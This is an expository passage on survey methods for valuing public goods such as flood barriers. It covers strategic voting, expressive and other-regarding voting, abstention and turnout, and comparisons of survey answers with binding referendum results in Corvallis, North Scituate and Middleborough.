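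In *One-and-One-Half-Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello try to remove the surprise of a second price. They tell people at the start that the cost lies between two amounts, such as $75 and $150, and then ask about one of them. They ask about the other only if the first answer doesn't already imply the second, so someone who refuses $75 is never asked about $150. In their data, this method gave more consistent answers and more precise estimates than the double-bounded question. But A still knows that the barrier might cost only $75, so A has a reason to refuse $150.

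### More than two options

Researchers can also ask people to choose one of several versions of a project. In *Strategic Voting in Three Option Choice Experiments*, Underwood describes three-option questions as common in valuing natural resources, although the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem means they can't guarantee truthful answers.

In the earlier choice between a folding barrier, a permanent wall and doing nothing, C preferred the folding barrier but sometimes did best to vote for doing nothing, to help block the wall. Suppose C would gain $40 from the folding barrier and lose $60 from the wall.

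If C has no idea which options are popular, it should vote for the folding barrier. That vote could gain it $40 in a close race against doing nothing, or $100 in a close race against the wall. A vote for doing nothing could save it $60 in a close race against the wall, but would cost it $40 in a close race against the folding barrier. C should switch its vote from the folding barrier to doing nothing only if it thinks a close race between the wall and doing nothing is more than three times as likely as either of the other close races.

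A researcher who sees C choose to do nothing will wrongly conclude that the folding barrier isn't worth its price to C. Carson and Groves add that a warning about exaggerated survey answers can cause the same mistake. If the warning convinces C that the folding barrier has less support than C had thought, C may switch to doing nothing. The estimated value then falls, and the researcher may credit the warning with removing a bias that C never had.

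Truthful answers are more likely when people know little about each other. Carson and Groves report that Collins and Vossler (2009) assigned values to participants and made each of three options equally likely to attract the other voters. Participants chose broadly truthfully but made some mistakes, generally more when the rule for picking the winner was complicated.

The problem can also disappear if the authority will provide all but one of the options. If a county is going to close one of its four boat ramps, a boater who uses only one ramp should name it as their favorite, because losing any of the others wouldn't matter to them. This doesn't help with flood barriers, since the street will get only one.

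### Naming an amount

An open-ended question, which asks for the most a person would pay, could in principle reveal C's exact value. But C's best answer depends on what it expects the barrier to cost and how it thinks the council will use the answers.

| What C expects | C's best answer |
|---|---|
| A fixed bill of $100, with the council adding up the answers to decide | As much as the council will believe |
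| A fixed bill of $130, with the council adding up the answers to decide | $0 |
| A bill equal to whatever C says | Less than $110 |
| A bill set later by the real cost, with C's answer counting as a yes if it is at least that much | $110 |

In the last row, the council turns each amount into a vote once it knows the cost. If C says $90, the council will count it as a no at a cost of $100, although C would gain $10. If C says $150, the council will count it as a yes at $130, and C could lose $20. Saying $110, C's true value, gives C the right vote at every possible cost. This works only if the answers can't affect the cost and the council uses them only to see whether each is above or below it.

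Some surveys instead print a list of amounts, called a "payment card", and ask people to pick one. Carson and Groves suspect that the card makes people less sure of the real cost. In their model, this uncertainty usually brings answers that are too low closer to the true value. They therefore expect estimates to be somewhat low, but not grossly low, with a few suspiciously high answers.

Vossler and Holladay (2018), in *Alternative value elicitation formats in contingent valuation*, worked out conditions under which open-ended questions and payment cards are incentive-compatible, and used them to design a survey about flood control in New York City. Their open-ended question gave average values statistically similar to those from a single vote, but their payment card did not. A more conventional open-ended question gave significantly lower values, and fewer people thought their answers to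 it mattered.

This suggests that the instructions matter more than whether people answer yes or no or name an amount. However, the conventional question changed both the incentives and people's belief in their own influence, so either could have lowered the values. The payment card result also shows that question formats with good incentives in theory can still produce different answers in practice. In a laboratory experiment by Vossler and Zawojska (2020), however, single votes, double-bounded questions, payment cards and open-ended questions produced statistically indistinguishable values when all four were incentive-compatible, according to Zawojska and Krawczyk.

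### Paying people to reveal their type

All these designs require people to believe that their answers might affect policy. In 2019, Cvitanić and colleagues proposed choice-matching, which instead gives people a reason to be truthful about a project that may never happen. Zawojska and Krawczyk tested this method.

Researchers surveyed Warsaw residents aged up to 40 about solar panels in public spaces, asking for the most they would pay in extra tax each year for five years. Before that, each respondent said how they would divide 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. The researchers randomly selected three respondents and carried out their chosen divisions.

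In the choice-matching version, three more people would have their 1,000 zloty divided according to the average choice of people who had named similar amounts for the solar panels. Someone who wants to keep most of the money has a reason not to name a high amount for the panels, because that would probably put them in a group that gives a lot to the forest. Someone who wants to give a lot has a similar reason not to name a low amount.

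After dropping the fastest answers, the researchers compared 100 people who answered the choice-matching version with 95 who answered an ordinary open-ended question. The choice-matching group gave significantly higher values. This is consistent with people understating their values in ordinary open-ended questions and choice-matching correcting it. But nobody knows what the panels were worth to these people, and the longer instructions, which included examples about paying for the environment, may have raised the answers in some other way.

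The method also assumes that people who place similar values on the solar panels want to give similar amounts to the forest. Suppose a resident would give 900 zloty to the forest but pay only 20 zloty for solar panels. This resident does better by naming a high amount for the panels, because that puts them in a group of generous givers. Even for people who fit the assumption, the incentive is weak, since only three of the 103 who completed this version would have their money divided this way. Only 58% said they definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% for the ordinary version.

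### A series of separate votes

A researcher can also ask people to vote yes or no on several projects, one at a time. Vossler and colleagues prove that truthful voting is still a dominant strategy if people care about the outcome, payment is enforceable, more yes votes never hurt a project, and three further conditions hold:

1. The government will carry out at most one of the projects.
2. Each project matches exactly one policy that the government might adopt, with the same features and cost.
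3. Each vote affects the chance of only one policy, and no other vote by the same person affects that policy.

As before, let U₀ be a voter's utility under the status quo. Let Uₖ be the voter's utility if project k goes ahead, and Pₖ the chance that it does. Voting falsely on some of the projects changes the voter's expected utility by the sum, over all the projects, of

(Pₖ after the false vote − Pₖ after the true vote) × (Uₖ − U₀).

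Each term is zero or negative, for the same reason as in a single vote, so the sum is too.

Voting becomes harder if the street might carry out two projects. Suppose C would pay $110 for either a barrier or a pump, but only $130 for both, and each has a levy of $100. C wants one of them but not both, so it should support the barrier if voters will reject the pump and oppose the barrier if they will approve the pump.

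In *Combinatorial Voting*, Ahn and Oliveros (2010) give a similar example from California, where voters in 2006 faced two separate measures to fund transport. Someone might have wanted either measure but not both. Ahn and Oliveros show that when voters' preferences are linked in this way, voting sincerely on each measure is never an equilibrium.

In another of their examples, nearly everyone wants both of two measures to pass, but slightly prefers neither to only one. A few people want neither, and a few want only the first. If the large majority votes yes on both, a vote on the first measure matters only when half of the other voters want neither. In a large election, some of the remaining voters will want only the first measure, so the second must be failing. A yes vote would then pass the first measure alone, which the majority likes least. By this reasoning, the majority votes no on both,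 and both fail. Few real voters are likely to think so carefully about a tie that will almost never happen, and the problem disappears if the government can carry out only one project.

The second condition fails if the council uses votes on several barriers to design another one that nobody has voted on. The third fails if the council builds whichever barrier gets the most yes votes. If A would gain $60 from a tall barrier and $30 from a low one, it should vote against the low one to help the tall one win. A researcher would then think that the low barrier wasn't worth its price to A.

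An experimenter can keep the votes separate by drawing one at random to count and ignoring the rest. Carson and Groves doubt that people would believe this in a survey, because governments don't usually collect information and then ignore most of it.

### Planting trees in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues tested a series of votes on planting rows of trees on farmland in Quebec. The trees would stand along a stream or act as a windbreak beside a road, in one row or three, over 300, 600 or 1,000 metres. Each of the 220 participants voted on 12 projects, at a personal cost of C$10, C$25, C$50 or C$75.

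The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four treatments. In three, participants received C$100 and might have to pay for a real project. In the fourth, a survey, they received C$50 and paid nothing. All participants knew that policymakers would see the results.

| Treatment | How the votes were used | Participants | Spread of values (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lottery | A die picked one of the 12 projects, which went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes | 58 | C$21.64 |
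| Combined lottery | Each yes put a chip for that project in a bag, each no put in a black chip, and one draw decided | 55 | C$37.10 |
| Undisclosed rule | Participants learned the rule only after voting (a die picked one project and the majority decided) | 52 | C$32.51 |
| Survey | Policymakers received the results, and nobody paid | 55 | C$33.10 |

The two lotteries are mathematically the same. With 58 people casting 12 votes each, each yes vote raises that project's chance by 1 in 696 in either lottery. The researchers thought the combined lottery might make it less obvious that the votes were separate.

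Average values did not differ significantly across the three treatments with real payment, even when participants didn't know the rule. Values varied much less in the separate lottery, so clear rules may reduce careless or confused answers without changing the average. A quarter of the people who didn't know the rule said thinking about other people's votes had affected at least one of their own, but most said it had affected only one or two.

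Values were higher in the survey than in the separate lottery. For three rows of trees along 600 metres of road, the average was C$59.63 in the survey and C$45.05 in the lottery. This 32% gap would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if the true averages were the same.

Participants also rated how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. When the researchers excluded the 25 survey participants who thought their influence was weak at best, the survey responses no longer differed significantly from those in any of the real-payment treatments. The researchers therefore concluded that surveys can work if people see more than a weak chance of influence.

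The conclusion rests on only 30 people's answers, and a smaller group makes any difference harder to detect. It has some further support from the researchers' estimates, which imply that each step up their six-point scale of belief in influence lowered the stated value of the 600-metre project by about C$8. In the later Quebec wetlands survey, however, people with a stronger belief in their influence were willing to pay much more. Belief in influence therefore doesn't have a consistent effect that researchers could use to correct their estimates.

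The survey also didn't specify whether a tax or donations would pay for any later policy. Participants who expected donations had a reason to say yes too often, so a clearly compulsory payment might have narrowed the gap.

### Telling people to treat each vote separately

Surveys often ask people to consider each project on its own. Vossler, Keiser and colleagues (2025), in *Information Scripts and the Incentive Compatibility of Discrete Choice Experiments*, tested this instruction in a survey about cleaning up rivers and lakes in the American Midwest. People who received it were willing to pay more for improvements that covered a larger area, while people who didn't were willing to pay less. The researchers attribute the second result to strategic voting. For example, someone who has seen a small, cheap clean-up might vote against a larger one to improve the small one's chances.

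The instruction also made people more likely to report beliefs that fit several of the conditions for truthful voting. Two scripts about payment had no significant effect on beliefs, and one that linked a household's cost to its income seems to have contributed to the lower values for larger areas. It may be easier to persuade people that votes are separate than that they will really have to pay.

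A series of votes can also reveal differences that single votes miss. Whitehead and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Giguere, Moore and Whitehead in which values rose with project size when people voted on several projects, but not detectably when the researchers used single votes. The greater precision from repeated votes helped, though people who see both a small and a large project may also pay more attention to size.

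### When more answers are worth the risk

A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one if it is much more precise. Suppose single votes give an unbiased average value with a standard error of $12. Adding a second price reduces the standard error to $8 but lowers the estimate by $5 on average. The typical error is then √(8² + 5²), or about $9.40, so the second price is worth adding. With four times as many people, the standard errors halve but the bias stays the same. The typical error is $6 with single votes and about $6.40 with the second price, so the single vote is better. If the bias were $15, the single vote would be better at either sample size.

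Extra questions therefore make most sense in small surveys, when any bias is likely to be small. They can also help when the researcher knows the direction of the bias. If a barrier costs $100 per household and a method that tends to understate values gives an average of $130, the council can be fairly confident that the barrier is worth building. If the same method gave $90, the council could not tell whether the barrier was worth building.

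A series of votes is also useful when a council needs to compare many versions of a project. The features and cost of the tree-planting projects could be combined in 48 ways. At 70 people per combination, asking each person to vote only once would have required 3,360 participants. The Quebec experiment used half of the combinations and collected 2,640 votes from 220 people, though a researcher learns less from 12 votes by one person than from one vote by each of 12 people.

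Earlier studies suggested that surveys with hypothetical payments overstate the total value of a good but correctly measure how much more people would pay for a better version. The Quebec results cast doubt on this. Participants valued an extra 100 metres of trees at about C$6.30 in the survey, compared with C$3.90 in the separate lottery.

A researcher who wants more information can ask for a single vote first, without mentioning that other questions will follow. The later questions then can't influence the estimate from the first votes. But the proof for a series of votes assumes that people see all the projects before they start, and people who have seen them all may no longer treat the first vote as separate from the others.

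## When voters weigh more than their own gain

Even a single vote that meets every condition of the proof can be a poor guide to what a public good is worth to voters. The proof shows that a false vote never helps a voter who cares only about their own barrier and bill. It doesn't show how much they would lose by voting falsely, and in a large district the loss is tiny.

### One vote among 10,001

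Suppose 10,001 households vote on the flood barrier at $100 each. Household B, which would gain $50, decides the result only if the other 10,000 split exactly in half. Usher (2011), in *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, compares the other votes to coloured balls drawn from an urn. If each of N other people votes yes with probability p, the chance of an exact split is about

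√(2 ÷ πN) × [4p(1 − p)]^(N/2).

| What B believes about the other 10,000 | Chance that B's vote decides | Average cost to B of a false no |
|---|---|---|
| Each votes yes with probability 50% | 0.8% | 40 cents |
| Each votes yes with probability 51% | 0.1% | 5 cents |
| Each votes yes with probability 52% | 0.0003% | A hundredth of a cent |
| Each votes yes with probability 55% | Practically zero | Practically nothing |
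| The yes share could be anything from 45% to 55% | 0.1% | 5 cents |

The chance falls so quickly because the formula assumes that B knows p exactly. With a million other voters and p at 51%, the formula gives a chance of about 10⁻⁹⁰. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability*, says people believe such figures partly because of innumeracy. Real voters have only a rough idea of how others will vote. The last row of the table uses a simpler method that Usher also describes, which treats every result within a plausible range as equally likely.

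B therefore has a reason to vote truthfully, but it may be worth only 5 cents, and almost any other motive could outweigh it.

### Cheering for a cause

Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argue that voters mostly act on other motives. In their theory of expressive voting, voters are like football fans, who cheer because they enjoy supporting their team, not because one more cheer might win the game.

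In Reason's *The Booth and Consequences*, Lomasky imagines a referendum on taxing everyone $100 to help the poor abroad. If a voter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, voting yes costs one cent on average. If every voter gets a dollar's worth of satisfaction from supporting the poor, the tax passes unanimously, even though each would have rejected it if the choice were theirs alone.

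D and E could vote yes for the same reason, as they did when their votes were unlikely to bind. In an evenly split district they would vote yes even if the vote were binding, because a false yes costs D only about 32 cents and E about 64 cents. A researcher would then conclude that the barrier is worth at least $100 to households that value it at $60 and $20. Brennan and Lomasky point out in *The analytics of decisiveness*, a chapter of their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*, that their argument only needs the chance of deciding the vote to be well below one, not tiny.

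However, even a weak incentive to vote truthfully is enough if no other motive opposes it. B wants the barrier and probably enjoys supporting it too. Lomasky accepts that people mostly express support for things that are also in their interest. Self-interest and the wish to express a view conflict when people approve of a cause but wouldn't pay much for it, which may be common in surveys about wetlands or whooping cranes. They can also conflict when voters dislike the people who would benefit. Lomasky suspects that secret ballots favour malice over kindness, because nobody can blame the spiteful voters or thank the generous ones.

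Experimenters test the theory by changing the chance that a vote decides the outcome. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, count two studies that clearly support it, three that support it weakly and four that don't support it. One of the clearest is *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, by Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009). Their voters chose between an option that paid them more and one that was fairer and better for the group. One vote, picked at random, decided the outcome, so the experimenters could set each voter's chance of deciding it anywhere from 9% to 100%. Among those who voted, support for the fair option was higher when that chance was low.

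In Tyran's *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (2002), 220 people voted in classrooms on whether everyone should donate about $10 that the experimenter had given them. People who thought their votes wouldn't matter were no more generous than the rest, but people who expected others to vote yes were more likely to do so themselves. They may simply have liked being on the winning side. Kamenica and Egan Brad had 459 people vote on whether to share money equally, and the chance that a vote would decide the outcome made no difference to how people voted.

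People also disagree about which option is the moral one. In *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016) offered participants a choice between equal incomes and unequal incomes with a larger total. They found signs of expressive voting among left-wing participants but not among right-wing ones.

The size of the sacrifice seems to matter as well. In *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, Momsen and Ohndorf (2022) had groups of 3 or 11 people choose between two options that differed in how much they paid each member and how much they helped cut carbon emissions. When the greener option cost each person at most €1, 56.6% of votes in groups of 3 were selfish, compared with 40.5% in groups of 11. When it cost €1.50 or €2, the larger groups voted no greener than the smaller ones. They also voted no greener when voters had to click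 a button to find out which option was better for the climate, apparently because many preferred not to know.

Most of these experiments gave voters a far better chance of deciding the outcome than a real referendum does. Shayo and Harel, whose study Tyran and Wagner count as weak support, tested chances as low as 0.01%. At that chance, 40% of voters with money at stake chose an equal split, compared with 29% when the chance was 24%. Most people apparently voted the same way whether or not their votes were likely to matter. But if the 11-point difference is real, it is large enough to turn a defeat into a victory in the district survey where 45% of households would pay a $100 levy.

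### Counting the neighbours' gains and losses

Some voters want the result to benefit other people, and not only to feel good about their own vote. In Roanoke, Virginia, voters decided whether to fund flood protection for fewer than 10% of residents. *Social Preferences and Voting* (Messer, Poe and colleagues, 2008) reports that concern for others made people more likely to vote yes, based on a survey after the referendum.

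Messer and colleagues (2010) measured this concern in the laboratory. Because a yes or no reveals little, they invented a random-price vote. Each person in a group of three names the highest price at which they would vote for a program that pays each member a known sum. The experimenters then draw a price between $0 and $9.99. If at least two of the three named that price or more, the program goes ahead and all three pay the drawn price. Someone who cares only about their own money should name exactly what the program pays them, just as C should name its true value when the council turns stated amounts into votes.

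The 276 participants were students. When everyone in a group had the same value, they bid close to that value on average. When values within a group differed, at $2, $5 and $8, people with a $2 value tended to bid more than it and people with an $8 value tended to bid less.

This is what concern for others predicts. Suppose a voter treats a dollar gained or lost by another member as worth α dollars of their own. The best bid is then

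(own value + α × sum of the others' values) ÷ (1 + α × number of others).

Messer and colleagues estimated α at 0.057 when people were paying for a program. With that value, the best bids are about $2.46, $5.00 and $7.54. An extra dollar for another member raises a person's bid by about 5 cents.

Ordinary votes showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment with 174 students, people who valued the program at $2 were 12.9 percentage points more likely to accept a price of $2.50 in a mixed group than in a group where everyone valued it at $2. People who valued it at $8 were 13.1 points less likely to accept a price of $7.50 in a mixed group than in a group where everyone valued it at $8. In the mixed group, the three members would have paid a total of $22.50 for a program worth $15 to them combined.

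Concern for others also led to better decisions. With two uneven sets of values, it prevented 18% and 19% of the inefficient outcomes that purely selfish voting would have produced.

These bids would still give a cost-benefit analysis the right total, because $2.46, $5.00 and $7.54 add up to $15, the same as the true values. If everyone gives the others equal weight and counts the others' levies as well as their benefits, people with low values bid above them by the same total amount as people with high values bid below theirs. A researcher would get the average right but would underestimate how much people's values differ.

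The sum of stated values is too high when voters count their neighbours' benefits but not their neighbours' levies. On the street where A, B and C each value the barrier at $110, D at $60 and E at $20, the total is $410 against a cost of $500. If each household adds 6 cents for every dollar that the barrier is worth to the other four, the stated values add up to about $508, and the council builds a barrier that isn't worth its cost. Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, argues that analysts should add up only private values if people's concern for others respects what those others want. A neighbour who respected E's wishes would take into account that E would rather keep its $100 than spend it on a barrier it values at $20.

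Concern for others can also give voters more reason to care about the result. In a district of 10,001 households that gain $4 each on average, the total gain is about $40,000. Someone who values a dollar for another person at 5 cents has about $2,000 at stake, so a 0.1% chance of casting the deciding vote makes voting worth $2 instead of a few cents. Gelman, Edlin and Kaplan have used such concern to explain why people vote at all.

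But the $2,000 would far outweigh D's own loss of $40. D would vote yes because the barrier is good for the district, and no one could tell from the vote what the barrier is worth to D. Few people are likely to be that generous to 10,000 strangers. D also doesn't know the strangers' values, whereas the students knew the values in their group to the cent.

### When nobody is sure the barrier will work

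Voters may want the same thing but disagree about whether the project will deliver it. For example, each of the five households might gain $50 if the barrier works and lose $50 if it doesn't. Without further information, the barrier has a 50% chance of working, but each household gets a private tip from a different engineer, and each tip is right 70% of the time.

Under majority rule, B's vote matters only if the others split two and two. If they are following their tips, those tips cancel out, so B should follow B's own tip.

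Now suppose the barrier needs four votes out of five. B's vote matters only if three of the others vote yes and one votes no. Even if B's own tip is bad, that makes three good tips and two bad ones, so the barrier is 70% likely to work. B should therefore vote yes, against its own information. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) shows that in accept-or-reject votes in general, what voters learn from being pivotal can override their private information.

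The general proof doesn't cover this case, because it treats a voter's gain from the project as independent of how other people vote. Here, other people's votes are evidence about whether the barrier will work.

The problem is different when some people know much more than others. Suppose A has read the soil survey and knows that the barrier will fail, while the other four households think it has a 70% chance of working. If the council asks for net values, each of the four honestly reports 0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $50 = $20. A reports −$50, so the total is $30 and the council builds a useless barrier.

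Osborne and Turner (2010), in *Cost Benefit Analyses versus Referenda*, derive when this happens. If everyone wants the same thing and the less likely possibility turns out to be true, the sum gives the wrong answer when

number of informed people < (1 − 2r) × number of uninformed people,

where r is the probability that uninformed people gave to that possibility. On the street, r is 0.3, and 1 is less than 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

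A referendum can do better because the other four can abstain and let A decide. B's yes vote changes nothing if A also votes yes. If A votes no, B's yes creates a tie, and the useless barrier may then be built on a coin toss. Political scientists call this reason for abstaining the swing voter's curse.

Osborne and Turner conclude that a referendum is better than a cost-benefit analysis when people want the same thing but know different amounts. A cost-benefit analysis is better when people know their own values and those values differ, because it accounts for how strongly people feel.

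The comparison assumes that people vote strategically in a referendum but answer a cost-benefit survey honestly. If people are equally strategic in both, the two methods are equivalent. In the survey, anyone with a firm opinion would report the highest or lowest figure the council allows, and anyone without one would report zero. These answers amount to voting yes, voting no and abstaining.

A survey framed as a referendum may lose both advantages. It doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and an interviewer who presses everyone for an answer stops uninformed people from leaving the decision to A.

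### Leaving the voting and the reading to others

People who must pay a compulsory levy can still leave the voting to others. If B stays home and the barrier passes, B still gets the barrier and pays the same levy. In the evenly split district, where a coin toss breaks ties, going to the polls is worth 20 cents to B. This is half the cost of a false vote, because staying home leaves a tie instead of a defeat. If the trip takes a dollar's worth of B's time, B should stay home. If enough supporters do the same, they may lose a vote they could have won.

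As turnout falls, each vote becomes more likely to decide the result, so not everyone will stay home. Even so, models based on this reasoning predict negligible turnout in large elections. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) calls this prediction unrealistic and assumes instead that people act on the chance they think they have of deciding the result, which may be far from the true chance.

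School-budget referendums have lower turnout in larger districts. Hansen, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1987), in *The Downsian model of electoral participation*, found that a model in which voters weigh their chance of deciding the outcome accounts for almost all of the variation in turnout due to district size. Kaniovski and Mueller (2005), in *Community Size, Heterogeneity and Voter Turnouts*, suggest instead that larger communities vote less because they are more diverse. They found support for this explanation in Norwegian referendums on school language, so lower turnout in large districts isn't clear evidence of free riding.

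Low turnout can improve the decision if the people who stay home have little at stake. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) models school-spending referendums on the assumption that households with more to gain or lose are more likely to vote. The table shows three versions of the street in which only households with more than $45 at stake vote.

| Values of A to E | Worth building at $500? | If everyone votes | If only households with over $45 at stake vote |
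|---|---|---|---|
| $180, $150, $110, $60, $20 | Yes | Passes 3–2 | Passes 2–1 |
| $200, $150, $90, $60, $20 | Yes | Fails 2–3 | Passes 2–1 |
| $110, $110, $110, $60, $20 | No | Passes 3–2 | Fails 0–1 |

The partial vote gets all three decisions right, while the full vote gets only the first. But the partial vote would mislead a researcher about how many households value the barrier at $100 or more. In the second case, two-thirds of the votes are yes, although only 40% of households value it that highly. The improvement in decisions depends on people staying home because they have little at stake. If they stay home because they work long hours, the vote may favour the retired.

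People can also leave others to study the proposal. Suppose reading the engineers' report has a one in five chance of changing B's vote, and the change would be worth $50 to B if B's vote decided the result. B's vote has a 0.8% chance of deciding, so reading the report is worth 8 cents to B. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) studies a committee whose members can pay for information about a policy that a lobbyist wants. In that model, letting the most demanding member decide alone leads to better decisions than any other voting rule, and every member spends less on information.

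According to the theory in *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, compulsory voting should make the electorate better informed when information is easy to get. When information is hard to get, compulsory voting should make the electorate less informed, because the extra voters make each vote less likely to decide the result.

This weakens the case for letting uninformed voters abstain. The other four households can safely leave the decision to A only if A has read the soil survey, but A may have been counting on one of them to read it. A questionnaire can reduce the problem by bringing a description of the project to people's doors, though respondents may not read it carefully.

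## Checking survey votes against binding votes

Because each voter has only a few cents at stake, theory can't settle whether people vote truthfully, and researchers can't directly observe what a flood barrier is worth to household C. They can instead assign values to people in a laboratory and count the votes that match those values, or survey people about a proposal that also goes to a binding vote and compare the results.

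When an experiment assigns people their values, they don't have to work out what the good is worth to them, which is the hardest part of answering a real survey. A ballot shows how people vote when the result binds them, but not whether they vote by their values. If people vote for wetlands mainly because doing so feels good, a survey could match the ballot perfectly while both overstate what wetlands are worth to them.

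### Votes with assigned values

Poe and Vossler pooled four studies in which people actually had to pay if the proposal passed, and 92.2% of votes matched the assigned values. Taylor, McKee and colleagues (2001) ran one of those studies, *Induced-value tests of the referendum voting mechanism*, and also tested hypothetical payment. According to Vossler and McKee (2006), in *Induced-value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, 16.1% of the votes were wrong with real payment and 16.8% with hypothetical payment. Most of the errors came from people whose value was within $1 of the cost, and the errors were not skewed towards yes or no.

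This result is encouraging for surveys but does little to confirm the theory. People voted by their assigned values about as often when payment was hypothetical as when it was real, even though hypothetical payment gave them no financial reason to. The experiment shows that people can follow the rules of a yes-or-no vote, but not that incentives make them truthful.

Vossler and McKee ran a larger test with 264 students at the University of Tennessee. Each student voted on four proposals, each with a different type of question. Some students knew exactly what the good was worth to them, while others knew only a $2 range and had their exact value set by a die roll after they voted. When payment was real, students did best by answering every question truthfully, because the experimenters drew a cost at random and converted any answer that wasn't already a yes or no into one at that cost.

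| Share of people who didn't give the best answer | Real payment, exact value | Hypothetical payment, exact value | Real payment, range of values | Hypothetical payment, range of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no at one cost | 6.9% | 8.1% | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| The same, with a follow-up about certainty | 11.1% | 9.7% | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| Yes or no to each of ten amounts | 34.4% | 21.9% | 72.4% | 53.3% |
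| Circle the highest acceptable amount | 50.0% | 33.3% | 64.9% | 70.6% |

Again, hypothetical payment made no clear difference. The longer questions appear to produce many more errors than the single vote, partly because they require more precision. A student with a value of $4.50 had to circle exactly $4, whereas most single votes were at a cost further from the student's value. But even if only errors of more than $1 count, 5.6% of people got the single vote wrong, compared with 18.7% for the ten separate answers and 42.6% for the circled amount. The same incentive to be truthful is apparently easier to act on in some formats than in others.

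Hypothetical payment matters little here, but it raised the yes share by about 18 percentage points in Taylor's votes on well-water guides. More generally, *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab* reports that experiments with actual goods keep finding a gap between real and hypothetical votes, but it counts only one such gap among the assigned-value experiments. This is probably because people value a guide or a recycling bin differently when they have to pay for it, while a value printed on a card stays the same.

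One assigned-value experiment did find a large bias. In *Investigating hypothetical bias*, Mozumder and Berrens (2007) made the good worth more as more people voted yes, so nobody knew its value when voting. Uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain the bias, since Vossler and McKee's students were uncertain too. But in Mozumder and Berrens's experiment, a yes vote also made the good more valuable to everyone else, so people could vote yes out of generosity.

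### Undecided voters in Corvallis

With a ballot, we again have to work out what the good is worth, and new problems arise. Vossler, Kerkvliet and colleagues (2003), in *Externally validating contingent valuation*, compared a survey with the result of a referendum in Corvallis, Oregon, on raising money for open space. One new problem was that some of the people surveyed answered "undecided", which was not an option on the ballot.

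The comparison depends almost entirely on how undecided respondents are counted. The election results imply that households would pay $48.89 on average. The survey estimate is $75.43 if they are left out, which is 54% too high, and $49.67 if they are counted as no votes, which is about 2% too high.

People who can't decide may well prefer to leave things as they are, so counting them as no is reasonable. But the researchers could tell which rule fitted only because they had the election result, and in another town the undecided might split evenly. If a survey finds 40% yes, 40% no and 20% undecided, support could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so a researcher who picks the rule after the vote can make a mediocre survey look accurate.

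Turnout causes a similar problem. Suppose 45% of a district supports a barrier, and 60% of supporters vote but only 40% of opponents do. The barrier then gets 55% of the vote. A survey of the whole district would be ten points off even if everyone answered honestly. Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003), in *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, addressed this in a study of another Corvallis referendum, on a riverfront project, by using only respondents they could confirm had voted. This doesn't correct for differences between voters who return questionnaires and those who don't.

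Opinions can also change between the survey and the ballot. If a campaign persuades 5% of voters that a barrier won't work, the survey will look biased even though everyone answered it truthfully. Surveying people at the end of the campaign avoids this, but they may then report how they have already decided to vote, whereas most surveys are used to value projects that nobody has campaigned about.

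### Water in North Scituate

Johnston (2006), in *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, had a better opportunity to compare survey votes with binding ones. The village of North Scituate, Rhode Island, was considering a public water supply. Official referendums there are expensive, so a village committee first wanted to know whether residents were interested. Johnston surveyed them before anyone had scheduled a vote, and each respondent voted once, at a levy experts considered realistic. The village then held a binding referendum at an estimated $250 a quarter.

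At $250, 48.4% of survey respondents said yes, compared with 45.7% of voters in the referendum. Johnston got this match without adjusting or recoding any answers.

The 2.7-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). But that p-value implies a margin of error of about 13 points, so the survey method could overstate support by as much as 16 points or understate it by as much as 11. The result only narrowly rules out a gap as large as the 18 points in the well-water experiments.

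North Scituate also offered unusually good conditions. Residents were familiar with tap water, the levies were believable, and the survey led to a referendum, so anyone who planned to vote no had a reason to say no in the survey. The comparison is a good test of the theory, but it doesn't show how well the average survey works.

### Middleborough, with and without the doubters

In November 2010, Middleborough, Massachusetts, voted on a property tax surcharge to pay for open space, recreation and protection of the town's water. A similar proposal had failed in 2002, and supporters kept this one quiet to avoid opposition. Researchers could therefore survey voters who mostly didn't know a referendum was coming.

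Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, compared the survey answers of confirmed voters with the vote result in each precinct. They also asked respondents how much officials would take the survey into account, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (definitely), and 19% chose 1. The figures here are from their earlier presentation, *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*.

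| Share voting yes | Ballot | All survey respondents | Respondents who saw some influence | Respondents who saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town (number of votes) | 53.5% (8,166) | 50.7% (478) | 57.4% (370) | 25.6% (91) |
| Precinct 1 | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 33.3% |
| Precinct 2 | 52.4% | 41.5% | 53.6% | 5.2% |
| Precinct 3 | 47.2% | 38.0% | 46.9% | 13.4% |
| Precinct 4 | 56.9% | 46.2% | 54.6% | 15.0% |
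| Precinct 5 | 53.7% | 54.8% | 62.4% | 36.4% |
| Precinct 6 | 48.4% | 47.6% | 52.7% | 37.3% |

The survey came within three points of the ballot result across the town, but it was about ten points too low in three precincts. Those gaps mostly disappear when the researchers exclude people who thought the survey would have no influence. Vossler and Watson conclude that surveys predict votes well among people who think their answers matter.

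The table supports this less strongly than it first appears to. Excluding the doubters reduces the average precinct gap from 6.0 points to 3.9, but it moves the gap for the whole town from 2.9 points in one direction to 3.9 in the other. With only 51 to 68 believers in each precinct, gaps of this size could be due to chance.

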